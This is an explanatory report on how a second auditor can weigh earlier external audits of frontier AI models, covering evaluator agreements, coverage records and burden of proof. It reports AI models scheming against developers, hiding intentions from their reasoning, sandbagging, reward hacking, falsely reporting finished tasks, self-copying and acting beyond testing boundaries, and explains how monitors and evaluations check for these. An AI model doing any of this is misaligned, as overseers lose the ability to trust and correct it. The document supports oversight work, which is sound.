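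Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. Audits at the two highest levels could cost several million dollars a year.

As of November 2026, AAL-1 is feasible, and AAL-2 looks feasible if the developer opens its records and lets its staff talk. The dates for AAL-3 and AAL-4 assumed significant investment, and neither level appears to be available yet. A second auditor should therefore assume that any existing audit relied on the developer's honesty. The earlier audit offers little help if the second auditor's conclusion depends on the developer not having hidden something.

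### AEF-1 and the Forum's minimum conditions

The AI Evaluator Forum, founded in December 2025, is a group of evaluation organisations that includes METR, SecureBio and Transluce. It has tried to standardise the terms on which evaluators work. Brundage and colleagues describe its AEF-1 standard as the first set of standards for evaluating frontier AI.

As they describe it, AEF-1 covers most of the six questions. Payment must not depend on results, and evaluators must disclose possible conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the developer. Evaluators must be free to choose their methods, measures and criteria for success. An assessment that meets the standard also discloses who did the work, its scope, and any limits on access or publication. A second auditor can use those disclosures to answer much of the checklist without seeing the contract.

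The Forum went further in an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), published on September 18. An embedded evaluator is an outside evaluator who works inside a developer for weeks or months with access to internal systems. More than 100 people signed the letter, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. It sets five conditions:

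- **Independence:** evaluators keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts. Developers don't own or govern them, do other significant business with them or reward particular findings.
- **Different viewpoints:** developers embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them say where they disagree with each other or with company staff.
- **Transparency:** evaluators disclose their methods, findings, access and terms. They can speak directly to the company's board, and developers can redact only for a limited time and for listed reasons, such as security and privacy.
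- **Protection from retaliation:** developers do not punish unflattering findings with lawsuits, and evaluators have funding that survives a dispute.
- **Access:** evaluators see what the developer's own senior risk assessors see, except for sensitive data about customers and other third parties, and can talk to relevant staff one on one.

Evaluators wrote many of these terms for themselves, so the letter's requests for a lot of access are unsurprising. But the letter also restricts evaluators, for example by ruling out other significant business with the companies they examine.

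The second auditor should check the earlier auditor's contract even if that auditor has published good principles, because a general policy does not show what an evaluator agreed to in a particular case. SecureBio, which tests for biological risks and follows AEF-1, says developers have no authority to redact its results to hide unfavourable findings. Yet SecureBio is in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers of outside evaluator, and evaluators in that tier need Anthropic's approval to publish. A developer with that power can hide a finding without redacting it, by refusing to approve the whole report.

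### The agreements of late 2026

In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed outside evaluators. Anthropic announced its agreement with METR on October 15. OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce on November 16. Transluce will review OpenAI's own tests of how its models behave.

| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and Apollo | OpenAI and METR | OpenAI and Goodfire |
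|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | METR takes no fee, but developers give it free access and computing | No terms reported | METR takes no fee | No terms reported |
| Duration | No end date reported | Four months | No end date reported | No end date reported |
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, without customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | Samples from one large training run | Models' internals, including during training |
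| Staff interviews | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Freely with pre-approved staff; Apollo must involve OpenAI before substantive talks with others who approach it | No terms reported | No terms reported |
| Publication | No veto; narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public | Two reports; OpenAI may ask to redact confidential material, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | No terms reported | Goodfire will publish some of what it learns |

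Six METR staff have Anthropic hardware and office space, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Reuters had earlier reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish, but Anthropic became more open as talks went on. METR can also explain the nature of a redaction without revealing its content, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. A later auditor would then know where the gaps are.

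This agreement meets the checklist best of the four, though Anthropic still chose METR. METR had raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so it depends on developers mainly for access.

Six people may also be too few. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, argued that they would spend most of their capacity keeping up with internal documents. Krell's firm sells security services, but his point is sound. A second auditor needs to know which documents METR read, as well as which it was entitled to read.

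**OpenAI and Apollo.** Apollo, a British organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, will have a team of six at OpenAI to assess four claims about whether OpenAI's models might secretly work against their developers. These include claims that training did not reward such behaviour and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. According to terms quoted in the newsletter thezvi, Apollo may explain how any redactions affect its conclusions, but OpenAI can ask it to remove even the evidence that supports a conclusion. OpenAI can also withhold information for reasons of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, according to Mother Jones.

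**OpenAI and METR.** METR will look for misaligned behaviour, which conflicts with the developer's intentions, in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. METR can sample checkpoints, which are versions of the model saved at different points in training. It sets its own priorities within that run and the agreed access, but OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope is narrower than METR had proposed. A second audit of OpenAI could rely on METR's findings about this run, but not extend them to the company's other models.

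**OpenAI and Goodfire.** Goodfire makes tools for studying what happens inside a model. It will help OpenAI monitor and debug training, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. thezvi likens this to contract work and cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The work may well make the models safer, but a second auditor should treat it as technical help rather than an audit unless Goodfire also publishes its own conclusion on a safety claim.

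According to Stan Ventures, a marketing company, OpenAI's earlier policy on external testing was to pay assessors or subsidise their computing, without tying payment to results. The payment terms are missing, so the second auditor should confirm whether the new agreements follow that policy.

### Apollo's attestation rule

An unusual rule in Apollo's agreement with OpenAI allows Apollo to publish what it learns from talking to OpenAI's staff only if Apollo can establish the finding independently or OpenAI formally attests that it is true. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

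Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was off for a weekend. If Apollo finds the gap in the system's logs, it can publish the finding, subject to redactions. If it can't see those logs, it has to ask OpenAI for an attestation. OpenAI might confirm the gap, correct a misunderstanding or decline to attest.

The rule protects OpenAI from having a rumour or an honest mistake published. But it gives OpenAI the most control over facts that Apollo cannot check against records, and those are the facts for which staff are most valuable as a source. The second auditor should mark every attested fact in Apollo's reports as a claim by OpenAI. A refusal to attest does not show that the engineer was right, but the second auditor can use it to decide which logs to request.

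### Whether OpenAI kept Altman's pledge

On September 12, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Critics say the November agreements fall well short of this. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seemed really allowed to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI staff's internal messages on Slack. thezvi adds that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

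OpenAI's head of frontier assurances, Lama Ahmad, replied that the company was giving "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models our researchers use". OpenAI also said that embedded evaluations have no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to staff it has not pre-approved. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the company presented the programme as support for its commitments under the White House Accord.

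The critics are right about the wording. An employee doing similar work could ordinarily talk to colleagues without involving management and read at least some internal messages, and Anthropic's agreement with METR shows that a developer can offer access much closer to that. The Accord is a separate commitment, so OpenAI could satisfy it without keeping Altman's promise. But a broken promise about access doesn't make the findings wrong, and Apollo could do excellent work on its four claims with the access it has.

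### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

Auditors learn less from access to staff if the staff are afraid to talk. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, orally and without details, that it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added in the post, which The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces. He believes the real reason was his warnings that people were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that Balesni said OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside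 safety organisations. Balesni denied sharing any of OpenAI's intellectual property.

OpenAI, by contrast, said an investigation found that the three researchers had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that there had been "a significant breach of trust" beyond what they described in their open letter. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'* quotes the company's statement that it had never fired anyone for raising concerns and remained committed to embedding outside assessors. The Associated Press noted in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) that the company did not publicly explain what the breach was.

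The public evidence does not settle who is right, but the dispute puts later interviews at risk either way. OpenAI's staff now know that three colleagues lost their jobs in a dispute that involved contact with outside evaluators, and some may tell Apollo or METR less as a result. A second auditor can ask whether the interviews were private and whether staff had written permission to speak. If staff had neither privacy nor permission, their lack of complaints is weak evidence that nothing was wrong.

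### Why developers limit access, and how evaluators reply

Developers have real reasons for some of these limits. Evaluators dispute how far those reasons go.

Outside testers can create security risks. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that two external partners had reported incidents in which its models' activity went beyond the intended testing boundaries. METR also reported two security incidents of its own in 2026, including the theft of a key for using public models, though it believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors can limit such risks by working on the developer's premises and on monitored devices. METR and Redwood accepted such terms at OpenAI in the summer, when they were escorted on site and used OpenAI devices that never left the building. Security is therefore a better reason to control how auditors access material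 than to deny them access.

Developers fear that evaluators could pass trade secrets to a rival, especially when the same organisation works for several competitors. Evaluators accept confidentiality, and Apollo Research says it restricts sensitive information to as few people as practical. The day before Anthropic announced its agreement, METR proposed that developers allow private staff interviews and timely publication, and disclose access limits and redactions. A difficult case remains when the same technical detail is both a valuable secret and important evidence of risk. An evaluator who has seen the detail can tell readers whether it affected the conclusion, but readers then have to trust that judgement.

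There is less disagreement about personal data. The Forum's letter exempts sensitive customer data from its demand for access, and Anthropic withholds customer data from METR. But an auditor who can't see customers' conversations may struggle to check a claim about how people misuse a model.

Brundage and colleagues say that if a developer refuses access without adequate justification, the auditor should draw an adverse inference (count the refusal against the developer), as financial auditing standards allow. A second auditor can apply the same idea to limits on the earlier audit. If the developer explains that it withheld customer records to protect privacy, the second auditor can look for another way to test the claim. If it withheld safety test results and won't say why, the second auditor shouldn't rely on the earlier conclusion about those tests.

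## Establishing what the earlier audit covered

Even an auditor with full control of its work may have examined only part of what the developer claims. The second auditor therefore needs a coverage record, a written account of what the earlier audit tested, on which version of the model, with what access and effort, and what it left out. The record has a separate entry for each safety claim, because an audit can test one claim thoroughly and another only slightly.

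### How HireVue described its audit

HireVue sells software that lets employers interview job applicants by video and scores the answers automatically. In 2019, when the software also analysed applicants' faces, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a US campaign group, complained about it to the Federal Trade Commission. HireVue later commissioned an audit from O'Neil Risk Consulting and Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA), the firm of the mathematician Cathy O'Neil.

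In January 2021 HireVue announced that it had stopped analysing faces, and that ORCAA had found its assessments worked as advertised on fairness and bias. ORCAA had audited only HireVue's ready-made assessments, as employers used them to hire people early in their careers. Alex Engler, a fellow at the Brookings Institution who had read the report, objected that it did not show all of HireVue's assessments to be unbiased. Critics had complained about the facial analysis and the predictions of employees' performance, and ORCAA had examined neither.

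HireVue had a fair reason to leave facial analysis out of the audit, because it was dropping the feature, but that reason does not apply to the performance predictions, which were also left out. Even if ORCAA's work was excellent, an employer using a HireVue assessment that the audit did not cover had no evidence from it about that assessment.

### What goes in the record

In *Audit Cards* (2025), Leon Staufer and colleagues proposed reporting the context of an AI evaluation in an audit card. The card states who the auditors were, what they examined, what methods they used, what access and resources they had, what protected the integrity of the process and how others could review the work. Most of the existing evaluation reports that Staufer and colleagues analysed left out important parts of this context, such as conflicts of interest and the level of access to the model.

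A second auditor needs much of the information on an audit card, but arranged by claim. Each card describes a whole audit, which may have tested one claim on the released model and another on an older version.

Some claims are too broad for a single entry. For example, Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) divides "Our model does not scheme against us" into the four claims that Apollo will assess at OpenAI. One is that strong tests suggest the model has no tendency to subvert its developer's controls. Another is that the model never tried to subvert them during internal use. A month of testing could support the claim about tests but not the one about internal use, which depends on records of what the model did inside the company.

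Later sections also use the following invented case. A developer called Fernley releases a model, Fernley 4, on June 1 and makes 12 safety claims about it. In May, a firm called Ashdown audited the model at Fernley's request. Four people worked on the audit for 15 days each. For the first week, Ashdown had only a checkpoint that Fernley had saved in April. Fernley then trained the model for two more weeks on long scientific and programming tasks, and the result became the released checkpoint. Ashdown received that checkpoint at the start of the second week of the audit. A second auditor now has to decide what to do with Ashdown's findings.

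One of the claims is that Fernley 4, even without its safeguards, gives a novice no material help in making a biological weapon. The full entry for that claim looks like this:

| Field | What the second auditor writes down | Entry for this claim |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | The exact version tested | The April checkpoint |
| Safeguards | Which were on, off or weakened | Filters off, on a version trained not to refuse |
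| Risk tested | The harm, and the task that stood in for it | Written questions about laboratory problems |
| Access | What the auditor could see and change | Prompts and answers, with summaries of the model's reasoning; no further training |
| Elicitation effort | How hard the auditor tried to bring out the capability | Two prompts per question, no web search |
| Time | Working days spent on this claim | 9 |
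| Exclusions | What the auditor left out, and why | Hands-on laboratory work (no budget) and languages other than English (no reason given) |
| Redactions | What the developer removed, and whether it affects the conclusion | The questions themselves; Ashdown states that this does not affect the score |
| Lapses if | Changes after which the finding no longer holds | Fernley trains the model further or gives it new tools |

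The April checkpoint scored 34%, below the 50% that Fernley and Ashdown had agreed beforehand would be a cause for concern. That is reassuring about the checkpoint, but Fernley then trained the model further. By its own terms, the finding therefore lapsed before anyone outside the company could use Fernley 4.

Claims about a company's practices need the same fields but different evidence. Prompting a model will not show an auditor who is allowed to copy its files. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) provide interview questions for each group involved in an AI system, a rubric for judging the process, and a report template adapted from accounting. They tried the framework on a tool for tagging business documents and another for allocating housing assistance, so how well it would work at a frontier developer is unknown.

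### Why the checkpoint matters

A model keeps changing until its developer stops training it. Late training may teach it to handle longer tasks, which makes it more capable, or to refuse harmful requests, which changes its behaviour but may leave it able to carry them out. Fernley's last two weeks of training were on scientific tasks, so the released model might well score higher than 34%.

Relying on an audit of an early version can also lead someone to judge the released model too harshly. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) mentions a "deceptive AI persona" in early snapshots of Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic then took steps to reduce. METR asked Anthropic for evidence about the behaviour and the effect of those steps, and got permission to talk to Apollo Research about what Apollo had seen when testing an early checkpoint. The early observations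 may not have applied to the released model, but someone who saw only tests of that model would not have known that there was a problem to look for.

A second auditor has to ask which model version produced each published result, because a list of the versions the earlier auditor received does not show this. OpenAI, for example, told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that outside assessors of its o3 model received early checkpoints as well as the final launch candidates.

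A finding about one version of a model can apply to another if somebody compares the two and finds no difference that matters. Anthropic's sabotage report did this by defining the future models to which its conclusion would apply. METR agreed that a later model, Opus 4.1, fell within that definition, but relied partly on technical details that Anthropic did not publish. The coverage record should identify the comparison and list who has seen the evidence for it. Nobody made such a comparison for Fernley's April checkpoint.

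### Use inside the company before release

Even a test of the exact checkpoint released to the public may provide little evidence about the model's use inside the company. Staff may start using a model months before release, so a test in the week before release would come too late to warn them. They may also run it with fewer safeguards, more computing power and access to the company's own code.

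Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of final checkpoints could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo wants to do the embedded work it recommends, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but its argument doesn't depend on that interest, because no test of a finished model can prevent harm that an unfinished one has already done. Apollo adds that many risks depend on the controls around a model, such as whether the company's monitors cover every place where the model runs.

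For each claim, the record should state whether the finding applies to the public product, internal use or both. If the earlier auditor tested only the public product, the entry for internal use should be "untested", even if both use identical model files.

### Safeguards, access and effort

Testing a model with its safeguards on shows what an ordinary user is likely to get, while testing with them off shows what it could do if the safeguards failed, if someone stole the model or if staff ran it without them. OpenAI says some of its outside cyber tests use lowered safeguards to measure capability, not how its public models ordinarily behave. Quoting a safeguards-off result as a description of the public product would overstate the danger. Treating a safeguards-on result as a measure of capability is a more worrying mistake, because a model that refuses every request may still be very capable.

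METR (2026) began its report on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by listing what OpenAI had given it: the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version, the model's raw reasoning, a setup guide for outside assessors, and updated answers to a questionnaire. This list would fill several fields of a coverage record. METR also disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the report.

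"Access" needs more than one entry. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, separate access to the model, information about the model and the time allowed. They also describe three kinds of access to the model:

- With black-box access, the evaluator can send prompts and read the output, sometimes including the model's reasoning.
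- Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words.
- White-box access covers everything, including the ability to train the model further.

Charnock and colleagues combine the kinds of access and information into three access levels, AL1 to AL3. These levels describe what the evaluator received and are separate from the similarly named AI Assurance Levels. The second auditor should keep the separate entries for each kind of access and information as well as the level, because an evaluator with white-box access and three days may find less than one with black-box access and two months. They report that Apollo and the UK's AI Security Institute each had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5.

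The record should state how much effort the evaluator put into getting the model to succeed, as well as what access it had. In reviewing Opus 4, METR thought the model might reliably complete hour-long software tasks with very expensive support, such as producing 1,000 answers and choosing the most common one. Anthropic had reported no tests of that kind. METR did not consider this strong evidence of danger, partly because the method was so impractical. But a finding that the model fails at hour-long tasks holds only for the amount of effort used in the test.

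The record also needs the number of attempts, because "no successful attacks" could describe 20 attempts or 2,000. Fernley claims that its model cannot break into a well-defended computer network on its own. Ashdown tested this 20 times, and the model failed every time. If the true success rate were 10% and the attempts were independent, the chance of 20 failures in a row would be 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, so Ashdown's result is quite compatible with that rate. Ashdown would have needed 29 straight failures to bring that chance below 5%.

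One useful check on the auditor's effort is to ask the developer whether it has ever got better results. Similarly, METR asked Anthropic to confirm that METR's access was enough to bring out performance comparable to the best Anthropic had seen internally. If a developer can't confirm this, the auditor's score is probably too low.

### Separating public from non-public evidence

METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report shows how to record evidence that readers cannot see. METR was reviewing a developer's own risk assessment, but an auditor can record the evidence behind an earlier audit in the same way.

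The review lists the public evidence, such as test results and the observed behaviour of released models, separately from what Anthropic supplied privately. The private material consisted of written answers, interviews and internal documents, including the unredacted report and a draft critique of it by one of Anthropic's teams. METR also tried to mark each place where private evidence had influenced its conclusions.

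METR then divided Anthropic's case into 16 claims. For each claim, it rated the reasoning and said whether it agreed, and for all but one it also rated the information supplied. It agreed with 14 and "mostly" agreed with the other two, which were that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks and that it was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals. Overall, METR judged the risk of catastrophic sabotage to be very low. Someone who read only that verdict would miss both reservations and might not realize that the report dealt only with sabotage. METR's agreement is therefore no evidence about whether Opus 4 could help a novice make a biological weapon.

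The record should separate what an auditor checked from what the developer told it, as an exchange between METR and Anthropic shows. METR worried that training might have taught Opus 4 to leave bad intentions out of its written reasoning, which would make them harder to detect. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on that reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. If METR had recorded the first answer as its own finding, a later auditor could have relied on the mistake.

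METR also reported that it could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more effective computing power (a measure that also counts better training methods) had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models. It had Anthropic complete a list of assumptions that its review depended on, and wanted to check the answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them. By publication it had interviewed only one, who did not contradict the company in any substantial way. METR could publish the list but not the answers. A second auditor should therefore record those answers as statements by Anthropic, with slight support from one interview.

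When an audit report has redactions, it is important to record whether the missing material could change the conclusion. METR found that the only redacted details material to its assessment were the computing estimates and the differences between Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic's public report said that METR had seen the estimates and gave some details of the differences. A later auditor would therefore know which redacted material to request.

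Some auditors will not be allowed to explain this much. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to do so "meta-transparency" and treats OpenAI's agreement to it as an essential part of the pilot. If the earlier auditor had no such right, the record should mark any unexplained gap as unknown, because the missing material may not have been harmless.

### Transluce's review of OpenAI's own tests

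An audit can also examine the tests a developer runs on its own models. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review, due to start in early December 2026, of OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations. These test for behaviour such as deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task as intended. According to OpenAI's description, quoted by thezvi, Transluce will examine the "quality and coverage" of the evaluations.

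A coverage record for this audit shows both how much of the model's behaviour OpenAI's tests cover and how much of OpenAI's testing Transluce can see.

On the first layer, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, published on December 3, gives some idea of what Transluce may find. OpenAI tests whether its agents attack systems outside their task, expose sensitive data or mislead users about obstacles, and says it is still extending these tests to longer interactions and more realistic research work. When it compared test results with behaviour in real use, models that often reasoned about how they were being evaluated respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that scored better in the tests still tended to behave better in real use. So a test may rank two models correctly but give the wrong rate of misbehaviour for both. Such a test could support a claim that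 a new model is safer than the last one, but not a claim that the new model ignores warnings less than 1% of the time.

On the second layer, Transluce will see a selection of the evaluations, a handful of models including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, the models' raw reasoning, many transcripts of earlier runs and documents from OpenAI's safety cases. It can also run some of its own tests. Seeing only a selection of the evaluations makes coverage difficult to review, because Transluce cannot tell from those what OpenAI fails to test. It would need at least a list of the rest. OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI declined and how this affected its conclusions.

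The agreement forbids Transluce from publishing results about internal-only models, and OpenAI can ask it to redact intellectual property and other non-public information. The unredacted findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. A second auditor who has only the public version should therefore mark internal-only models as "tested, results not public" rather than "untested", because the results exist and the auditor can ask OpenAI for them. The omission is still awkward, because Apollo expects some of the most severe risks to come from internal use.

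Transluce calls the pilot a first step and says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI and Transluce plan about eight weeks of follow-up work in early 2027, with broader access and information on how test results affect release decisions. Even a wholly favourable report would show only that OpenAI's tests are sound, not that its models pass them.

### "Independently audited"

Fernley describes Fernley 4 on its website as "independently audited". The second auditor's record, shortened here to fit one table, gives more detail. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get round a model's safeguards, and weights are the numbers that make up a trained model.

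| Safety claim | Checkpoint | Safeguards | Person-days | What Ashdown found | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The public product refuses to help make biological weapons | Released | On | 6 | Refused 396 of 400 requests | English only |
| 2. It refuses to help make chemical weapons | Released | On | 5 | Refused 294 of 300 requests | English only |
| 3. Its filters block known jailbreaks | Released | On | 10 | Blocked 47 of 50 | No new jailbreaks |
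| 4. It does not reveal one user's data to another | Released | On | 4 | No leaks in 1,000 attempts | Other companies' add-ons |
| 5. The model cannot break into a well-defended network on its own | Released | Off | 11 | Failed all 20 attempts | Attempts costing over $50 each |
| 6. It rarely reports finishing a task that it has not finished | Released | On | 4 | False reports in 6 of 300 tasks | Tasks over an hour |
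| 7. Without safeguards, it gives a novice no material help making a biological weapon | April | Off | 9 | Scored 34%, against a danger mark of 50% | Released checkpoint; laboratory work |
| 8. It cannot copy itself to outside computers and keep running | April | Off | 6 | Failed all 10 attempts | Released checkpoint |
| 9. It does not deliberately do badly in tests | April | Off | 5 | No sign of it in 200 transcripts | Released checkpoint; full reasoning |
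| 10. Fernley's monitors catch AI agents that exceed their permissions | None | – | 0 | – | Everything |
| 11. Outsiders cannot steal the model's weights | None | – | 0 | – | Everything |
| 12. The model has not tried to get round controls during internal use | None | – | 0 | – | Everything |

Ashdown tested nine of the 12 claims and concluded that the evidence supported all nine. It tested six of them on the model now on sale and the other three on a checkpoint that the public never used. There is no evidence for the remaining three claims. A customer who reads "independently audited" could easily assume that the audit supported all 12 claims for the model now on sale.

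Five of the six claims tested on the released checkpoint are about the product with its safeguards on. Only the sixth, the network claim, is about what the released model can do without them. The three untested claims are all about what happens inside Fernley, and Ashdown had access to the model but not to the company's records or staff.

Customers can't tell from Fernley's phrase which claims have evidence behind them, though the phrase may still be true and Ashdown may have been entirely independent. Fernley could have written instead that Ashdown tested nine of the 12 safety claims, six of them on the released model.

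## Deciding who must prove what

Suppose Fernley disputes this record. Fernley says that Ashdown did examine its monitors (claim 10), in two meetings that the report doesn't mention. It also says that anyone who doubts this should show that the meetings never took place, which the second auditor can't do. If Fernley has the burden of persuasion, claim 10 stays untested. If the second auditor has it, Fernley gets credit for the examination even though nobody can describe it.

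Such disputes can be about whether the earlier audit covered a claim, whether its finding was sound, or whether the model is safe enough in the respect the claim describes. Answering yes to one of these questions doesn't settle the next. Ashdown covered the claim that Fernley 4 cannot break into a well-defended network, and nobody doubts that the model failed all 20 attempts. But 20 attempts are too few to rule out an occasional success, so whether the model is safe enough in this respect remains open.

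The burdens could reasonably fall like this:

| Question | Who brings the evidence | Who loses if it stays undecided | How strong the proof must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the earlier audit cover the claim? | The developer, with records made at the time | The developer, and the claim counts as uncovered | More likely than not |
| Was the finding sound? | The developer supplies methods and raw results; a challenger must then name a specific fault | Whoever wants to rely on the finding | More likely than not |
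| Is the model safe enough? | The developer, then anyone with contrary evidence | The developer | Stronger as the possible harm grows |

This allocation of the burden of proof is a working rule for the second auditor. No law imposes it, and California's legislators dropped the one presumption they considered. A developer that loses under the rule gets no credit for its claim, but this does not show that its model is dangerous. An authority that wants to punish the developer still has to prove its case in court.

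A vague suspicion that Ashdown was careless is not enough to reject its work as unsound. If the second auditor raises a specific objection, such as that Ashdown counted half-answers as refusals when it tested the biological-weapons claim, Fernley can respond by producing the transcripts. If the transcripts don't settle the matter, the finding can't support a conclusion. But the second auditor must prove any accusation that Ashdown was dishonest.

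### How strong the proof must be

*Understanding and Improving Privacy “Audits” under FTC Orders* (Gray, 2018) explains that the standard of proof in cases brought by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer privacy regulator, depends on whose order a company is accused of breaking. If the FTC issued the order, the government must show that a violation is more likely than not, but if a federal court issued it, the government needs "clear and convincing" evidence, which is a higher standard.

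For a safety claim, the right standard depends on what each kind of mistake would cost. Let *p* be the probability that the claim is true, given all the evidence. Let *A* be the cost of accepting a false claim and *R* the cost of rejecting a true one. Accepting the claim has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *A*, and rejecting it has an expected cost of *p* × *R*. Accepting is therefore the better choice when

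*p* > *A* / (*A* + *R*).

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the claim only has to be more likely true than false. That standard might suit Fernley's claim that its model rarely reports finishing a task it hasn't finished. If wrongly accepting a claim is 99 times as bad as wrongly rejecting it, the claim has to be at least 99% likely to be true, and a standard close to that might suit the claim about helping a novice make a biological weapon. Nobody can measure precisely how bad each mistake is, and *p* is a judgement too, but the formula shows why one standard can't suit both claims.

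The lower standard can apply to the coverage question even for biological weapons, because answering yes only means that the second auditor will consider the earlier evidence. If the records make it 70% likely that Ashdown ran a test on the released checkpoint, the second auditor can treat the claim as covered. The 30% doubt still weakens the finding when the auditor decides whether the model is safe.

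### Why the developer should have to show coverage

The argument for treating a claim as uncovered until the developer shows otherwise has four premises:

1. The developer holds the records of the earlier audit, or controls who sees them.
2. The developer gains if the second auditor relies on that audit.
3. The developer can disclose what the audit covered more cheaply than anyone else can find out.
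4. Treating an untested claim as tested usually does more harm than treating a tested claim as untested.

The first three are reasons to make the developer produce evidence. The fourth is the reason it should lose if the evidence is unclear.

**The developer holds the records.** Fernley has the contract, the report and its logs of which checkpoint it gave Ashdown. Ashdown has the working papers, but it probably needs Fernley's permission to share them. This premise is false for audits done without the developer, such as METR's tests of DeepSeek's models. In those cases, the auditor has the records and should produce them.

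Developers may object that whoever holds a record may not be free to show it, since working papers can contain trade secrets. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a few members of the audit team read such material on the developer's premises under a strict nondisclosure agreement. Where even that is too risky, they suggest having an AI system summarise the material, though the auditor would then have to trust the summary. Much of the evidence of what an audit covered is less sensitive, such as dates, version numbers and how many times the auditor ran each test.

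Relying on an earlier audit benefits the developer, the second auditor, who saves work, and everyone else waiting for one of the few qualified evaluators. An auditor on a fixed fee may be too willing to accept thin records, so it should publish what it accepted.

A company that hired a qualified assessor and passed may also feel unfairly treated when a later reviewer gives it no credit. Gray cites a dissent by Maureen Ohlhausen, then an FTC commissioner, who argued in a case against the company LifeLock that the agency should not fault a company's data security if an outside assessor had approved it. That is a reasonable argument against punishing a company that acted in good faith, but a much weaker one for telling the public that somebody tested a claim when the records don't show it.

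This premise is also reversed when the earlier finding was bad for the developer. Suppose the model had scored 60% on Ashdown's biology test, above the danger mark of 50%. Fernley would then gain if the second auditor ignored the test, so a rule that treats undocumented claims as uncovered would reward Fernley for losing the records. The rule should therefore apply only to favourable findings. If there is credible evidence of an unfavourable finding, the developer should have to show why it no longer counts.

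**The developer can provide the information most easily.** A Fernley engineer could look up in minutes which checkpoint Ashdown used on a given day, while the second auditor might spend days trying to infer it from the model's answers.

Disclosure is riskier when the information is hazardous. The biology questions might show an attacker which laboratory problems matter most, and every new reader could leak them. The Frontier Model Forum notes that outsiders may be unable to replicate a test exactly if its methods reveal sensitive information. Fernley can show coverage without disclosing the questions, by giving their number, general subject and scores. But somebody has to read at least a sample to judge whether the finding was sound. One vetted biologist could do this at Fernley's offices and report whether the questions were hard enough, though everyone else would have to trust the biologist.

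Another worry is that a second auditor could keep asking for documents until the developer gave up. The coverage record can limit these requests. It has nine fields for each claim, so the nine claims Ashdown tested need 81 entries, many of which Ashdown should already have in its notes. Once Fernley has supported those entries, any further request should concern a specific doubt about a finding.

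**Wrongly assuming coverage does more harm.** If the second auditor wrongly treats the biological-weapons claim as covered for the released model, the public may use the model even though no outsider has measured its ability to help with such weapons. If the auditor wrongly treats the claim as uncovered, the worst likely result is nine person-days of repeated work.

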